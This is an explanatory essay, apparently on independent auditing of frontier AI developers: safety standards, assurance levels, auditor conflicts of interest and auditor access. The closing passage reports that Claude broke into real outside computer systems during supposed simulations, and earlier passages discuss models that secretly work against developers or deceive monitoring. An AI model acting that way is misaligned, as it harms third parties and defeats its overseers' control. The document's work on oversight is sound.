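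*Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) attempts to assess the adequacy of companies' published policies by scoring them against a long list of weighted criteria. One company scored 25% on outside vetting of its test methods because it sought such input only "as deemed appropriate" and named no organisations. The reviewers wanted outsiders to validate the methods, but the company's policy mainly had them supply information. This kind of scoring makes the judgement visible, and readers who disagree with the weights can change them. But the scores are based on documents, so a company that behaves badly could score higher than it should if its policy is well written.

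A real case had almost the opposite result to Larkfield's. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), the non-profit METR agreed with Anthropic that catastrophic risk from the models the company had in mid-July 2026 was low. But METR thought it plausible that those models had already crossed the company's own early-warning threshold, so it was less sure that Anthropic had applied its own rule correctly than that the risk was low. If METR had reported only a single pass or fail, readers would have missed one of those findings.

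### ISO/IEC 42001 and 42006

ISO/IEC 42001, published in December 2023, is a *management-system* standard, which means it sets requirements for how an organisation runs itself. The organisation must adopt a policy on AI, assign responsibility, assess risks and effects on people, audit itself and correct the problems it finds. An annex lists 38 controls, and the organisation selects the ones it needs to address its risks and justifies leaving out the rest.

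The standard sets no maximum error rate and lists no forbidden capabilities. A hospital and a chatbot company can therefore both use it, but two certified companies can accept very different amounts of risk. A certificate shows a buyer that a company is running a process, which is the kind of evidence Power distrusted.

ISO/IEC 42006, from 2025, adds AI-specific requirements, such as the competence of audit staff, to the general rules for bodies that certify management systems. Ghanem and Al-Bander argue that its impartiality rules, like those of the accounting profession, deal only with who controls the auditor. They want standards to cover two other weaknesses. The evidence often consists of logs that the auditee could have altered, and an auditor that uses AI tools built on the auditee's own model may share that model's blind spots.

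They put numbers on the shared blind spots with a formula from survey sampling. If *n* auditors' mistakes have a correlation of ρ, the group is worth

n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

independent auditors. With a correlation of 0.5, ten auditing programs built on the same model are worth about 1.8 independent ones, and no number of them is worth more than two. The 0.5 is only an illustration, and the real correlation will vary with the kind of fault.

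### The European standards

The EU is relying on harmonised standards for high-risk systems. In May 2023 the Commission asked CEN and CENELEC, two private European standards bodies, to write standards on ten subjects, but they missed the original deadline of April 2025.

| Standard | Subject | Progress |
|---|---|---|
| EN 18286 | The provider's quality management | Published in summer 2026 |
| prEN 18228 | Risk management | Draft, sent out for comment in May 2026 |
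| prEN 18282 | Cybersecurity | Draft, sent out for comment in May 2026 |

EN 18286 is the first standard to support the act, according to CEN-CENELEC's *EN 18286 in the Spotlight* (2026). Like ISO/IEC 42001, it covers how an organisation runs itself, but Adam Leon Smith's *prEN 18286, Artificial Intelligence* explains that "quality" here means compliance with the whole act. This is a more definite target than a company's own goals.

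According to the European Commission's *General FAQ*, a published standard creates a legal presumption of compliance only after the Commission has checked it against the act and listed it in the EU's Official Journal. Digital Policy Alert, a service that tracks regulation, reports that EN 18286 was listed on 14 October 2026.

The other two standards in the table are still drafts, as CEN-CENELEC's *AI Risk Management* (2026) and the catalogue entry for CEN-CENELEC's *prEN 18282* show. The entry gives 12 January 2027 as the publication date for the cybersecurity standard. If the bodies keep to that date and the Commission lists the standard promptly, providers of hiring or credit software will have less than 11 months to apply it before their obligations begin. The lack of finished standards matters most for providers of biometric systems, who need standards for the system itself to avoid a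 notified body, because EN 18286 covers only the provider's management.

### AEF-1 and the standards for frontier evaluations

None of these documents sets out how an evaluator should test a frontier model. In *GPAI Evaluations Standards Taskforce* (2024), Paskov, Berglund and colleagues found no quality standards for evaluations of general-purpose models. Several have appeared since then, mostly partial or in draft. The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science (2026), a group of government bodies from nine countries and the EU, issued guidance on automated tests, but it does not cover agents or "red-teaming", in which people try to provoke bad behaviour. NIST, the US standards agency, released a draft method for designing one's own evaluations and took comments until October, according to ANSI's *NIST Seeks Comments on New AI Evaluation Framework* (2026).

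AEF-1, a standard dated 4 December 2025, deals with the conditions under which evaluators work, covering independence, access and transparency. It includes a checklist for the evaluator to complete. It comes from the AI Evaluator Forum, a network that the non-profit Transluce founded and chairs, according to Transluce's *Governance* page. *The AI Evaluation Ecosystem* (2026) lists METR, RAND and the institute that Brundage leads among the forum's founding members, and notes that the European AI Office has endorsed key provisions of the standard. AEF-1 doesn't set a score at which a model becomes too dangerous, so even when an evaluation fully meets the standard, readers may still have to decide whether the result is alarming.

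Bak-Coleman (2026) argues in *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation Pt. 2* that even the independence rules are too loose. The checklist question covers only evaluation staff who "simultaneously" work for the developer or a direct competitor, so someone who left the company last month, or hopes to join it next month, can answer no. Medical and scientific journals usually ask about past years as well. PNAS, which Bak-Coleman cites, asks about the previous 48 months. In METR's assessment of Anthropic in November 2026, one evaluator was in talks with the company about a job, and the checklist still recorded "No". METR apparently disclosed those talks itself, but the rule did not require a different answer. This is the same problem as Larkfield's, except that it involves an evaluator instead of a developer.

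Bak-Coleman also notes that AEF-1 bars the developer under test from controlling the evaluator but does not expressly bar a rival from doing so. The document has these gaps even though it runs to about 19 pages, against roughly one for the medical editors' policy. A first edition will have gaps, though, and AEF-1 at least gives critics exact wording to object to. In September 2026 the AI Evaluator Forum asked for more in an open letter, *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026). The Forum argued that evaluators who work inside a frontier company should have no other significant business with any frontier company and should accept no payment that depends on their findings.

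### Four levels of assurance

Brundage and colleagues propose AI Assurance Levels (AALs) to show how much confidence an audit of a frontier developer deserves. Each level involves more time and access than the one below.

| Level | What the auditor needs | What it can detect | What it cannot rule out |
|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1, limited | Weeks to a few months; queries to several versions of one system; some internal documents | Dangerous abilities that standard tests bring out; glaring gaps between policy and paperwork | Abilities that need skilled prompting; practice that differs from the paperwork; any deliberate concealment |
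| AAL-2, moderate | Months at least; a partial view inside key systems; decision records; interviews across the company | Carelessness; cherry-picked results; departures from policy in the areas sampled | Problems in areas not sampled; secret training runs; sophisticated fraud |
| AAL-3, high | Several years; full access to all models; authority to examine anything | Most concealment; major secret training runs | Deception that corrupts the monitoring itself; tampered hardware |
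| AAL-4, very high | Continuous checks of hardware and logs; several independent teams; surprise inspections | Deliberate deception, including fairly small secret training runs | Entirely new ways to cheat; unknown flaws in well-studied cryptography |

In January 2026 they recommended AAL-1 as a minimum for frontier AI and AAL-2 as a near-term goal for the leading companies. They judged AAL-3 very difficult at best and AAL-4 infeasible for now. AAL-4 is for situations such as an agreement between the United States and China, where each side assumes the other will cheat. They estimate, with what they call great uncertainty, that AAL-1 would cost $300,000–$600,000 and that AAL-3 and AAL-4 would cost several million dollars a year. Their rough starting figure for AAL-2 is $1 million, which is small for any company large enough to need an Illinois audit, so cost alone is a weak reason to stop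 at AAL-1.

The wording of an auditor's conclusion should change with the level. Brundage and colleagues' sample AAL-1 conclusion is that a three-week evaluation through ordinary remote access "found no evidence" that the system reliably helps with novel cyberattacks. At AAL-2, the auditor can state positively that it reproduced the company's tests and that the company followed its release rule. Brundage and colleagues admit that AAL-1 would not count as an audit under some other industries' standards.

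Much of the difference between levels comes from how much of the company the auditor looks at. Brundage and colleagues call one common mistake *portfolio blindness*, in which the auditor examines the public chatbot but never sees a riskier model that only staff use. Another is *configuration drift*, in which the company gives the model a new tool or loosens a filter after the audit, so the auditor's conclusion no longer applies to what people are using.

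The levels measure how much confidence an audit provides, not how strict its standard is. An AAL-3 audit would show with near certainty that Larkfield had followed its virus rule, even though the rule was bad. Brundage and colleagues avoid this problem in their proposal by having auditors also judge companies against regulations and the industry's best practice. A buyer or legislator who asks only for "a higher AAL" would not necessarily get an audit against those additional standards.

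### "Generally accepted auditing standards" in a field with few

Legislators who want a serious AI audit may require it to follow "generally accepted auditing standards". The phrase comes from company accounting, where accounting principles govern how a company presents its finances and auditing standards govern how the auditor checks them. Auditing standards require the auditor to stay independent, plan the work, gather enough evidence and report in a set form. A law that borrows only these standards specifies how an AI auditor must work, but not what the auditor should check against.

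Even the second set contains little for AI. *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?* (2026) reviews surveys of the field which found that auditors still lack shared standards and tools. If "generally accepted" means whatever most AI auditors do, a few firms could meet the test by agreeing with one another.

The phrase is more usefully read as a reference to the general rules accountants already have for checking things other than accounts. The main international one, ISAE 3000, requires the auditor to decide at the outset whether the criteria are suitable, meaning relevant, complete, reliable, neutral and understandable. An auditor who took this seriously might decline to give Larkfield a clean report, on the ground that a rule that ignores refusals and search tools is incomplete. But under ISAE 3000 the auditor also presumes that criteria are suitable if they come from law or from a recognised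 expert body with an open procedure, unless something suggests otherwise. A statute that tells companies to write a framework and auditors to check compliance with it could therefore discourage the auditor from questioning the criteria. Legislators could avoid this uncertainty by naming a standard and its version, or by having a public body recognise standards, as the EU does with its Official Journal.

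### Who writes the standards

ISO, CEN and CENELEC are private associations whose members are national standards bodies. Experts nominated by the members draft the standards, often on an employer's time, and the members vote on them. NIST describes the US government as "just one among many participants" in a system led by the private sector.

There is a good case for letting private bodies write the standards. The people who know how to test a model for security flaws mostly work in industry and research. A company that sells in thirty countries would rather meet one standard than thirty, and regulators save the expense of writing their own. The delay to the AI Act's high-risk rules seems to weaken the usual claim that private bodies are also faster.

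The objection is that these experts end up deciding not only how to measure a difference in error rates between women and men, which is a technical question, but also how large a difference is tolerable, which is a political one. The AI Act largely addresses the political question with words like "acceptable", which a committee then has to make precise. Trade unions, consumer groups and equality bodies have a place in the European committee, where Smith counts 17 organisations with partner or liaison status. They can comment on drafts, but only the national members vote, and a small charity will struggle to send someone to years of meetings.

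The process narrowed further in October 2025, when the technical board of CEN and CENELEC adopted exceptional measures to speed up the AI standards, according to the European trade union confederation (ETUC, 2025). A draft approved at the comment stage can now skip the final vote, and the committee deals with the comments in the next version. CEN-CENELEC's *Update on CEN and CENELEC's Decision to Accelerate the Development of Standards* (2025) says the step is temporary and the comment stage stays open to everyone. That is true, but a union that spots a serious flaw may see the standard take effect before the flaw is fixed. EN 18286 apparently did go to a final vote, which closed on 11 June 2026 according to the catalogue entry for CEN's *Artificial intelligence* (2026).

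The Commission's review before it lists a standard is the main public check, and member states and the European Parliament can also object formally. The review is limited by the Commission's expertise, and a shortage of that expertise is one reason for using private bodies. Responsibilities would be divided more clearly if legislators set the tolerable level of harm and experts decided how to measure it, but legislators often avoid setting that level because choosing a number is unpopular.

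### Whether the public can read them

Standards bodies get part of their income from selling their standards. In 2018 two non-profits, Public.Resource.Org and Right to Know, asked the European Commission for copies of four harmonised standards, mostly on toy safety. The Commission refused, citing the standards bodies' commercial interests, and the EU's General Court upheld the refusal in 2021.

On 5 March 2024 the Court of Justice overturned both decisions. It reasoned that harmonised standards are part of EU law because of their legal effects, and that people must be able to find out what the law requires of them and of others, so there was an overriding public interest in disclosure. The ruling concerned only requests to the Commission for documents. It did not abolish copyright in standards or order the standards bodies to post them free of charge. In the United States, Public.Resource.Org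 had won a related case in 2023, when a federal appeals court held that posting standards incorporated into law is fair use.

The court's reasoning should cover EN 18286 now that the Commission has listed it. It does not cover ISO/IEC 42001, which has no such status in EU law and costs about 200 Swiss francs, whereas AEF-1 is free online. A job applicant in Berlin can therefore ask the Commission for the European standard used for a hiring tool, but would have to buy the ISO document to learn what the vendor's certificate means.

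## Choosing and paying the auditor

Under most laws, the auditee chooses and pays its own auditor. Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013), in *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, wrote that they knew of no market in which the audited party didn't hire the auditor directly. Their examples included company accounts, food safety and carbon offsets. Even good criteria leave room for judgement, and a client who can hire someone else next year has some influence over the auditor's judgements.

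### The conflicts of interest

An auditor that wants its client to hire it again can favor the client without lying, by accepting a weak explanation, describing a serious problem as minor, or ending its investigation a day early. Clients can also look for an auditor known to be lenient, which rewards leniency even if nobody mentions it.

An auditor that also sells advice to its client has a stronger conflict of interest, because an adverse report puts its consulting income at risk as well as its audit fee. It may also have to judge its own firm's work. If the firm's consultants had helped the hypothetical developer Larkfield write its weak rule on viruses, the audit team would have to criticise its colleagues. A fee that depends on the audit's result creates the most direct conflict. A bonus for finishing before a product launch creates a milder one, because it discourages the auditor from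 opening a new line of inquiry in the last week.

An auditor who owns shares in the auditee loses money if the report lowers the share price. Many people who understand frontier models gained their experience at the companies that build them and received shares while working there. Brundage and colleagues worry that excluding all of them would leave too few qualified auditors, so they would bar only the lead auditor from directly holding shares in the auditee and let other team members take part if they disclose their holdings. Job moves also create conflicts of interest. Someone who hopes to work for the auditee has a reason to please it, and someone who has just left it may have to assess decisions they helped to make. Brundage and colleagues suggest that recent employees could work as subcontractors on a narrow technical task instead of leading the audit.

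AI evaluators have a conflict of interest that accountants mostly don't, because they can test an unreleased model only if the developer lets them. Brundage and colleagues say that evaluators may soften their findings to avoid losing access to the next model. A non-profit that accepts no fees still faces this pressure, because its research and reputation depend on access.

Having few competent auditors and few possible clients makes all of these conflicts worse. An auditor can't easily afford to lose a client, and a regulator may hesitate to punish the only firm able to do the work. In other fields, rules often treat a client as a threat to independence once it supplies 10% or 15% of the auditor's yearly fees. An AI auditor whose only clients were the six signatories of the White House accord would get about 17% of its fees from each if they all paid the same. Brundage and colleagues think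 AI may need a higher threshold, which would let such a firm qualify but wouldn't make it less dependent on its clients.

### What an honest report costs the auditor

Suppose an auditor expects $10 million in future fees if it keeps a client, equal to ten yearly moderate-assurance audits at about $1 million each. If the client is 90% likely to renew the contract after a favourable report and 50% likely after an adverse one, an honest adverse report costs the auditor an expected 40% of $10 million, or $4 million.

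Now suppose that the auditor writes a favourable report that the client doesn't deserve. There is a 5% chance that someone finds out, and the penalty is $20 million. The expected cost is $1 million, so an auditor that cared only about money would be lenient and come out $3 million ahead. In general, leniency pays when

(*a* − *b*) × *F* > *d* × *P*

where *a* and *b* are the chances of renewal after a favourable and an adverse report, *F* is the value of the future fees, *d* is the chance of detection and *P* is the penalty.

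| Arrangement | Expected cost of an honest adverse report | Expected cost of leniency | What pays |
|---|---|---|---|
| Client chooses the auditor; 5% chance of detection | $4 million | $1 million | Leniency |
| An outside body assigns the auditor; 5% chance of detection | $0 | $1 million | Honesty |
| Client chooses the auditor; 25% chance of detection | $4 million | $5 million | Honesty |
| Client chooses the auditor and may also buy $5 million of consulting; 25% chance of detection | $6 million | $5 million | Leniency |

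Assignment works in the second row because the outside body awards the next contract without considering whether the last report pleased the company, so the chance of renewal is the same after either report. Better detection raises the expected cost of leniency, which breaks even in the first case at a 20% chance of being caught. The last row assumes that an adverse report lowers the chance of selling the consulting by the same 40 percentage points, which is enough to make leniency profitable again.

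A regulator could try to get the same result by raising the penalty, but with a 5% chance of detection, the penalty would have to exceed $80 million, which would bankrupt most AI evaluators. These figures are invented, and a real auditor would also lose other customers if it got a reputation for carelessness. But catastrophic failures are rare, so a lenient report about catastrophic risk could go unnoticed for many years unless someone repeats part of the audit.

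### Bias that the auditor doesn't notice

This arithmetic assumes that lenient auditors know they are being lenient. *Conflicts of Interest and the Case of Auditor Independence* (Moore, Tetlock and colleagues, 2006) argues that professionals are often unaware of how far a conflict of interest has compromised them, and calls this process "moral seduction".

Moore, Tanlu and Bazerman (2010), in *Conflict of interest and the intrusion of bias*, ran three experiments on whether people can set such an interest aside. In the first, 139 auditors from a Big Four accounting firm read five cases in which the accounting rules gave no clear answer. Half were told to imagine that the company had hired them, and half that an outside investor had. Those who imagined working for the company approved its accounting 29% of the time, compared with 21% for those who imagined working for the investor, although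 nobody's pay depended on the answer. The auditors had reason to be on their guard, because the consent form had "Auditor independence and bias" in its title and they had recently come from Arthur Andersen, which closed after a conviction for obstructing justice. The difference might be larger among auditors who weren't expecting a test of their independence.

The second experiment used 112 members of the public in groups of four: a buyer, a seller and an agent for each. All four read the same information about a company, which a panel of professors had valued at $14 million. After advising their clients, the agents gave the experimenters a private valuation, with a $3 reward for getting close to the professors' figure. The sellers' agents valued the company at $17.6 million on average and the buyers' agents at $9.8 million. The buyers' agents believed that their role had moved their estimate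 by only about $0.1 million, but their average was $4.2 million below the professors' figure.

Some of these agents received a fixed fee, some earned more if their client got a better price, and some hoped for more work from the client. Their private valuations did not differ significantly between the three pay schemes. In the third experiment every agent had a fixed fee, and the gap between the two sides was still about $5 million. Talking to the client for a few minutes beforehand made no significant difference either.

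These results suggest that regulating fees alone may not secure independence, since agents with nothing to gain from a biased answer still gave one. Penalties may also reduce bias less than the arithmetic suggests, because people can't correct a bias they don't notice. But the experiments are limited evidence. The last two had only 56 agents each, so they could easily have missed real differences between pay schemes. The agents had also begun by taking a side, which auditors aren't supposed to do, and the $3 reward was small.

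### The Gujarat trial

The best evidence that better incentives improve audits comes from Gujarat, an industrial state in western India. Since 1996, its High Court has required highly polluting plants to have a yearly environmental audit. Plants hired and paid private auditors, who visited three times a year, measured air and water pollution and reported to the state regulator. The scheme had respectable safeguards on paper. A firm could audit the same plant for no more than three years in a row, audit teams had to be recertified every two years, and the regulator could strike off an auditor for false reports.

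Regulators, auditors and plants all told Duflo and colleagues that the audit reports were unreliable. Prices also suggested this, since plants paid about 24,000 rupees on average for an audit, while a proper audit of a textile plant, the most common type of plant, cost about 40,000. Many auditors apparently reported some measurements they had not taken.

Working with the regulator, the researchers randomly divided 473 plants into two groups for the audits of 2009 and 2010. One group kept the old system. For the other, they made four changes:

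1. They assigned each plant an auditor at random.
2. They paid the auditor from a central fund, at a fixed 45,000 rupees, which covered the cost of the work and a small profit.
3. Engineers from independent colleges returned unannounced to measure a random 20% of the readings again, usually within a couple of weeks.
4. In the second year, auditors' pay depended on how closely their readings matched the engineers'. The least accurate quarter got 35,000 rupees and the most accurate half got 52,500.

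The repeat measurements also showed how inaccurate audits were under the old system. For soot and dust, its auditors reported that 7% of plants were above the legal limit, while the engineers found that 59% were. Nearly three-quarters of the auditors' readings were just under the limit, low enough for a plant to pass but not so low as to look suspicious. Across all pollutants, auditors falsely reported about 29% of readings as compliant.

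The four changes cut this false reporting by about 80%. Better auditors volunteering for the new system can't fully explain the drop, because some audit firms worked in both groups at once and reported more pollution where the new rules applied. J-PAL's *Improving Third-Party Audits and Regulatory Compliance in India*, a summary by a network of researchers who run such trials, notes that one can rarely observe whether auditors' reports are true. This is largely why the Gujarat result is valuable.

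Plants also cut their pollution, by an average of 0.21 standard deviations (a unit based on the normal spread of readings), mostly in water. Nearly all of the reduction came from the dirtiest plants, and the share of readings within the limit barely rose. Honest audits probably changed what plants did only where the regulator was likely to act on them. The regulator threatened closure or cut off utilities in more than 70% of cases where a plant exceeded the limit tenfold, but in fewer than 10% where the excess was under half the limit.

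Because the researchers introduced the changes as a package, the trial can't separate the effects of random assignment, central payment, repeat measurements and accuracy bonuses. Some non-randomised evidence hints at the effects of the bonuses and checks. Reported pollution jumped when the bonuses began, and auditors whose work the engineers had recently checked became more accurate even at plants under the old system. Duflo and colleagues argue that the changes depend on each other, because a plant could bribe its assigned auditor if nobody checked the work, and auditors known for leniency would still attract customers if plants could choose them.

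The money in the central fund was raised for the study, so the trial didn't test a levy on the plants. It also lasted only two years, and the researchers warn that the engineers might eventually have colluded with the auditors. They put the cost at about $1,300 per plant and, much more tentatively, the benefit at $7,300.

### Factories and garages

Other evidence is observational but covers far more audits. *Monitoring Global Supply Chains* (Short, Toffel and Hugill) studied 16,795 audits of 5,819 factories in 66 countries. A single company carried them out for international brands between 2004 and 2009, looking for problems such as child labour, underpayment and blocked fire exits. The study compared audits of the same factory over time. Auditors recorded 8% fewer violations when the factory or its agent paid than when the brand did, an average of 5.9 instead of 6.5. They recorded 4% fewer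 when the team included someone who had been to the factory before.

The researchers' own summary, *Monitoring the Monitors* (Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance, 2014), presents the second result as support for rotating auditors. Each extra training course taken by a team's best-trained member was associated with about 0.14 more recorded violations, so roughly four courses would offset the difference associated with the factory paying for the audit. A postgraduate degree made no clear difference.

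These gaps are much smaller than the ones in Gujarat. That may be because the auditing company had a worldwide reputation to protect and worked for brands that wanted to hear about problems. But nobody independently counted the violations in these factories, so the study can't show how many the auditors missed under either arrangement.

Competition among auditors can make them more lenient. New York State licenses private garages to test vehicle emissions, and *Customer-Driven Misconduct* (Bennett, Pierce and colleagues, 2013) examined 28 million tests at 11,423 of them. Each additional rival within 0.2 miles raised a garage's pass rate by about 0.07 percentage points. Since 7% of cars fail, each additional rival led a garage to pass about one in every hundred cars that should have failed. Garages that tested only their own organisation's fleet, and so had no customers to lose, did not respond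 to rivals. New garages responded several times as strongly as established ones.

The effect of competition also depended on the design of the test. It was concentrated in cars from before the 2001 model year and almost vanished for newer cars, which had to meet a stricter rule that made results harder to fake.

Chile's vehicle inspections show a similar pattern. *Competition and Misconduct in Certification Markets with Externalities* (Barahona, Montero and Skorin, 2026) found that misreporting began as soon as an inspector had a competitor. Giving each local market to a single inspector reduced approvals and emissions without making the service worse. Firms still competed for the right to serve a whole market, but no longer for each motorist.

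### What carries over to AI

AI auditors probably aren't immune to these pressures, although we can't tell from the studies how large the effect would be. Some parts of an AI audit can be checked in the same way as a pollution reading. If the developer keeps a copy of the tested model, a second team can repeat the tests and compare the scores. Other parts require judgment. The Illinois auditor has to decide whether a company has "substantially complied" and whether its senior safety staff have real authority, neither of which can be measured. These questions are ambiguous, much like those on which the Big Four auditors in the first experiment favoured whoever had hired them.

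The market for frontier AI audits is also smaller. Gujarat had hundreds of plants and a few dozen audit firms, while frontier AI has a handful of large developers and perhaps even fewer qualified auditors. Random assignment is less useful if there are only three auditors to choose from. But a regulator with so few audits to supervise could recheck part of every audit instead of rechecking a fifth of them.

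Brundage and colleagues give good reasons for wanting a large and varied pool of auditors, including broader expertise and less reliance on any one firm. The evidence from garages suggests that a bigger pool could backfire if developers still choose their auditors. New garages responded most to competition, and many AI auditors will be new firms looking for their first important client. Adding auditors should be much safer if an outside body assigns the work.

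The Gujarat prices also suggest that a low fee is a simple warning sign. A regulator that saw a fee of $50,000, a fraction of what even a limited-assurance audit of a frontier developer should cost, would have good reason to ask what the auditor had left out. But the regulator would need to know the fee, and the Illinois act doesn't list the fee among the things the audit report must contain.

### What the laws forbid

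Existing laws mostly forbid particular conflicts and leave the choice of auditor to the company.

| Law | Financial ties | Other services | Limit on tenure | Who chooses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Illinois act | Neither side may have a financial interest in the other; payment may not depend on results | No express rule | None | The developer |
| EU Digital Services Act | No conflicts of interest; fees may not depend on results | None related to the audited matters for 12 months before and after | 10 consecutive years | The platform |
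| EU AI Act (notified bodies) | Must be independent of the provider, its competitors and others with an economic interest in the system | No consultancy that could compromise its judgement | None | Usually the provider |
| New York City hiring law | No direct or material indirect financial interest during the audit | The auditor may not have helped develop, distribute or use the tool | None | Usually the employer or vendor |

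The Illinois ban clearly covers an auditor who owns shares in the developer, but the act doesn't define "financial interest". It is less clear whether the ban covers a consulting contract, free use of the developer's models or an auditor's talks about a job there. The act's ban on results-based fees is worth having, but the laboratory agents on fixed fees were biased too. The developer must also retain an auditor every year and may keep or replace the previous one, so the auditor faces the renewal problem annually.

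The disclosure rules in Illinois may be more useful to the public. The audit report must name the people involved, describe any conflicts of interest and carry the lead auditor's signature. Brundage and colleagues cite evidence from financial auditing that requiring a signature improves the work. The developer can redact the published report only for reasons such as trade secrets, security or legal requirements, so readers should usually be able to see the conflicts.

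Latham & Watkins expects these restrictions to shrink the pool of qualified auditors considerably at first, because accountants may not know enough about AI safety, and AI safety researchers may lack audit experience or independence. The firm advises developers to start looking for an auditor now and to consider firms that already audit cybersecurity. An early search has benefits for the public, but it also gives a developer more time to find an auditor it likes.

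The Digital Services Act deals more directly with consulting. A firm that has advised a platform on the matters under audit must wait a year before auditing it, and can't resume that advice until a year after the audit. This keeps the firm from judging its own recent advice. The firm can still sell the platform unrelated services, such as tax advice, whose fees could be much larger than the audit's.

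### Rotation, pooled payment and public assignment

Rotation is the most familiar of the stronger remedies, but on its own it looks weak. Gujarat already had a three-year limit when auditors were falsifying 29% of readings, and a ten-year limit is far looser. A company that has to change its auditor can choose another lenient one. Rotation also wastes knowledge, because a new auditor may need months to understand a complicated company. Duflo and colleagues suggest that where much knowledge would be lost, an auditor should keep an assignment for longer than a year. When the US Congress reformed company auditing in 2002, three former chairmen of the Securities and Exchange Commission supported compulsory rotation, but Congress left it out.

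A fixed term with no renewal might work better. If a developer had to keep its auditor for four years and couldn't hire it again afterwards, the auditor's report would not affect its future fees from that developer. But the developer would still choose the auditor, and the auditor would still want to attract other developers as clients. Legislators could write such a rule without creating a new agency.

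Under pooled payment, companies pay a levy into a common fund that pays the auditors. From 2027, Illinois will charge large developers a share of the cost of running its act, which would give the state a basis for collecting such a levy. The auditor's fee would stop depending on a client's goodwill only if the client also lost the power to choose its auditor. Otherwise, a company could still pick a lenient auditor and the fund would pay the fee.

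Brundage and colleagues also point to insurers as possible payers, because an insurer that underestimates a risk loses its own money. Two of their co-authors work for the AI Underwriting Company, which may stand to gain from that idea. The argument holds up to the policy's limit, but an insurer whose liability is capped at $100 million has little reason to pay for a careful study of a billion-dollar disaster. Brundage and colleagues don't recommend any one payment model, and in January 2026 they called for progress on alternatives by the end of the year.

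Public assignment of auditors is the most far-reaching option. Ghanem and Al-Bander grade audits on control of the auditor, and give the top grade only when someone other than the auditee both appoints and pays the auditor and the auditor has enforceable rights of access. They put most third-party audits of algorithms one grade lower because the auditee pays. A publicly assigned auditor can still share weaknesses with the auditee, such as blind spots that come from using the same AI model. The European Commission's power to appoint its own experts to evaluate a general-purpose model is already a partial example of public assignment.

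The main objection to letting the government choose the auditor is that it has interests too. It buys AI systems and wants its national industry to succeed, so officials might choose a compliant auditor for a favoured company or a hostile one for a company that had criticised them. A random draw from a published list would make this harder. Developers would also worry about being assigned an auditor that had just seen a rival's secrets, so a regulator might have to let them object to an auditor on stated grounds. The regulator would need to limit these objections, or they would become another way for developers to choose the auditor.

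The evidence favours assigning auditors and running repeat checks over the bans that most laws rely on, but it comes largely from one trial that tested assignment and repeat checks together. The checks are probably essential under either approach, because even an assigned auditor has no strong reason to work hard if nobody looks at the result. The bans still help prevent the most obvious abuses and cost little to adopt.

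### Who pays AI evaluators today

Brundage and colleagues write that philanthropy and payments from frontier companies currently fund AI assessment organisations. In January 2026 they estimated that the field had only a few hundred full-time specialists in frontier safety. METR had between 21 and 50 staff, and Apollo Research, which tests models for deception, had 15 to 20. The UK's AI Security Institute was much larger, with more than 100 technical staff and about £66 million a year of public money.

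Each source of funding makes an evaluator dependent in a different way. An evaluator paid by developers can lose its clients, and a charity can lose its donors, who may have strong views about AI or investments in it. METR has relied on donations and declined payment from developers for its evaluations, though it has accepted free model access and computing credits. A government institute doesn't depend on developers for money, but where testing is voluntary, it can test a model only if the developer agrees.

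The public often can't tell which of these applies, because the contracts are usually confidential. Brundage and colleagues found that some developers didn't even disclose who had tested their models. OpenAI has published excerpts from its agreements for pre-release testing. This helps, but standard contracts would help more, because a company could no longer quietly look for the evaluator willing to accept the narrowest terms.

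It isn't yet clear which auditors the signatories of the White House accord will hire. To judge how independent those auditors are, the public would also need to know their fees, what else they sell to the company and who can end the contract.

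## Getting access, testing and reaching a conclusion

Even an auditor with no ties to a company can report only on what the company lets it examine. Until recently, most AI evaluators saw little more than a customer does. A few now work in the companies' offices and can read records of models that the public has never used. An auditor's access determines which faults it can find, and therefore how much its conclusion is worth.

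### What each kind of access lets an auditor find

Casper, Ezell and colleagues (2024), in *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits*, described the kinds of access that people in the field still debate. An auditor with *black-box* access can only send the system inputs and read its outputs. *White-box* access also lets the auditor study the model's weights (the numbers it learned in training), watch its internal activity and retrain it to see what changes. *Outside-the-box* access covers material around the model, such as source code, training data, documentation and the company's own test results. Casper and colleagues argued that black-box testing, the usual kind at the time, was too weak for a rigorous audit.

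Black-box testing, in which an auditor can only query the model, is good at showing that a model can do something dangerous but poor at showing that it can't. Larkfield, the hypothetical developer, put 200 virus questions to its model and got a score of 74%. An auditor limited to queries would probably get about the same score on those questions, because the model would refuse some of them just as it did when the staff asked. If the auditor could also read the model's written reasoning, it might see the model work out a correct answer before declining to give it. With the weights, the auditor could train the refusals away, add a search tool and find that the model scores 88%. Company documents might show that Larkfield's staff had already run that stronger test and left out the score.

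Practice has changed quickly since 2024. In early 2026, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI let METR use their most capable internal models and read the models' raw reasoning for the pilot behind METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026). But access still varies between assessments. For what it called a preliminary assessment of Anthropic's model Claude Mythos 5.1 before its release, METR (2026) had ten business days of remote access with visible reasoning. It relied mainly on information from Anthropic, including scores on 212 benchmarks, answers to a questionnaire and an interview with one employee.

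Anthropic went much further in October 2026, when its *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced "employee-like access" for a METR team. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) reports that the six METR employees work in Anthropic's offices on company equipment. In the same article, Irene Solaiman, policy chief at the AI company Hugging Face, cautions that evaluators' expertise and repeatable tests matter as well as access.

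OpenAI signed agreements with four outside groups in November. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, quotes the terms, which offer source code, training data, monitoring systems, talks with staff and *checkpoints* (copies of a model saved partway through training), depending on what each evaluation needs. Mowshowitz, an AI commentator, welcomes the agreements but points out that they fall short of a pledge that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, made in September to give evaluators the same access as an employee.

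One of the four groups, Apollo Research, is sending six people for four months to find out whether OpenAI's models could secretly work against their developers. It will assess four claims: that training did not reward such behaviour, that strong tests do not bring it out, that models have not tried it during internal use, and that someone reading a model's reasoning would notice it. An auditor who could only query the models could make some progress on the second claim but could not assess the third, because the evidence is in OpenAI's own logs.

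In July 2026 Anthropic searched about 141,000 transcripts of cybersecurity tests and found three cases in which Claude had broken into other organisations' real computer systems. Claude had been told that it was in a simulation, but someone had left the test environment connected to the internet. According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026), the search relied on an AI agent and missed a set of transcripts. Staff found these in August while assembling records for METR, and they contained a fourth break-in, from January, which questioning the released model would not have revealed. The outside review helped before METR had read anything, because staff had to put the records in order.

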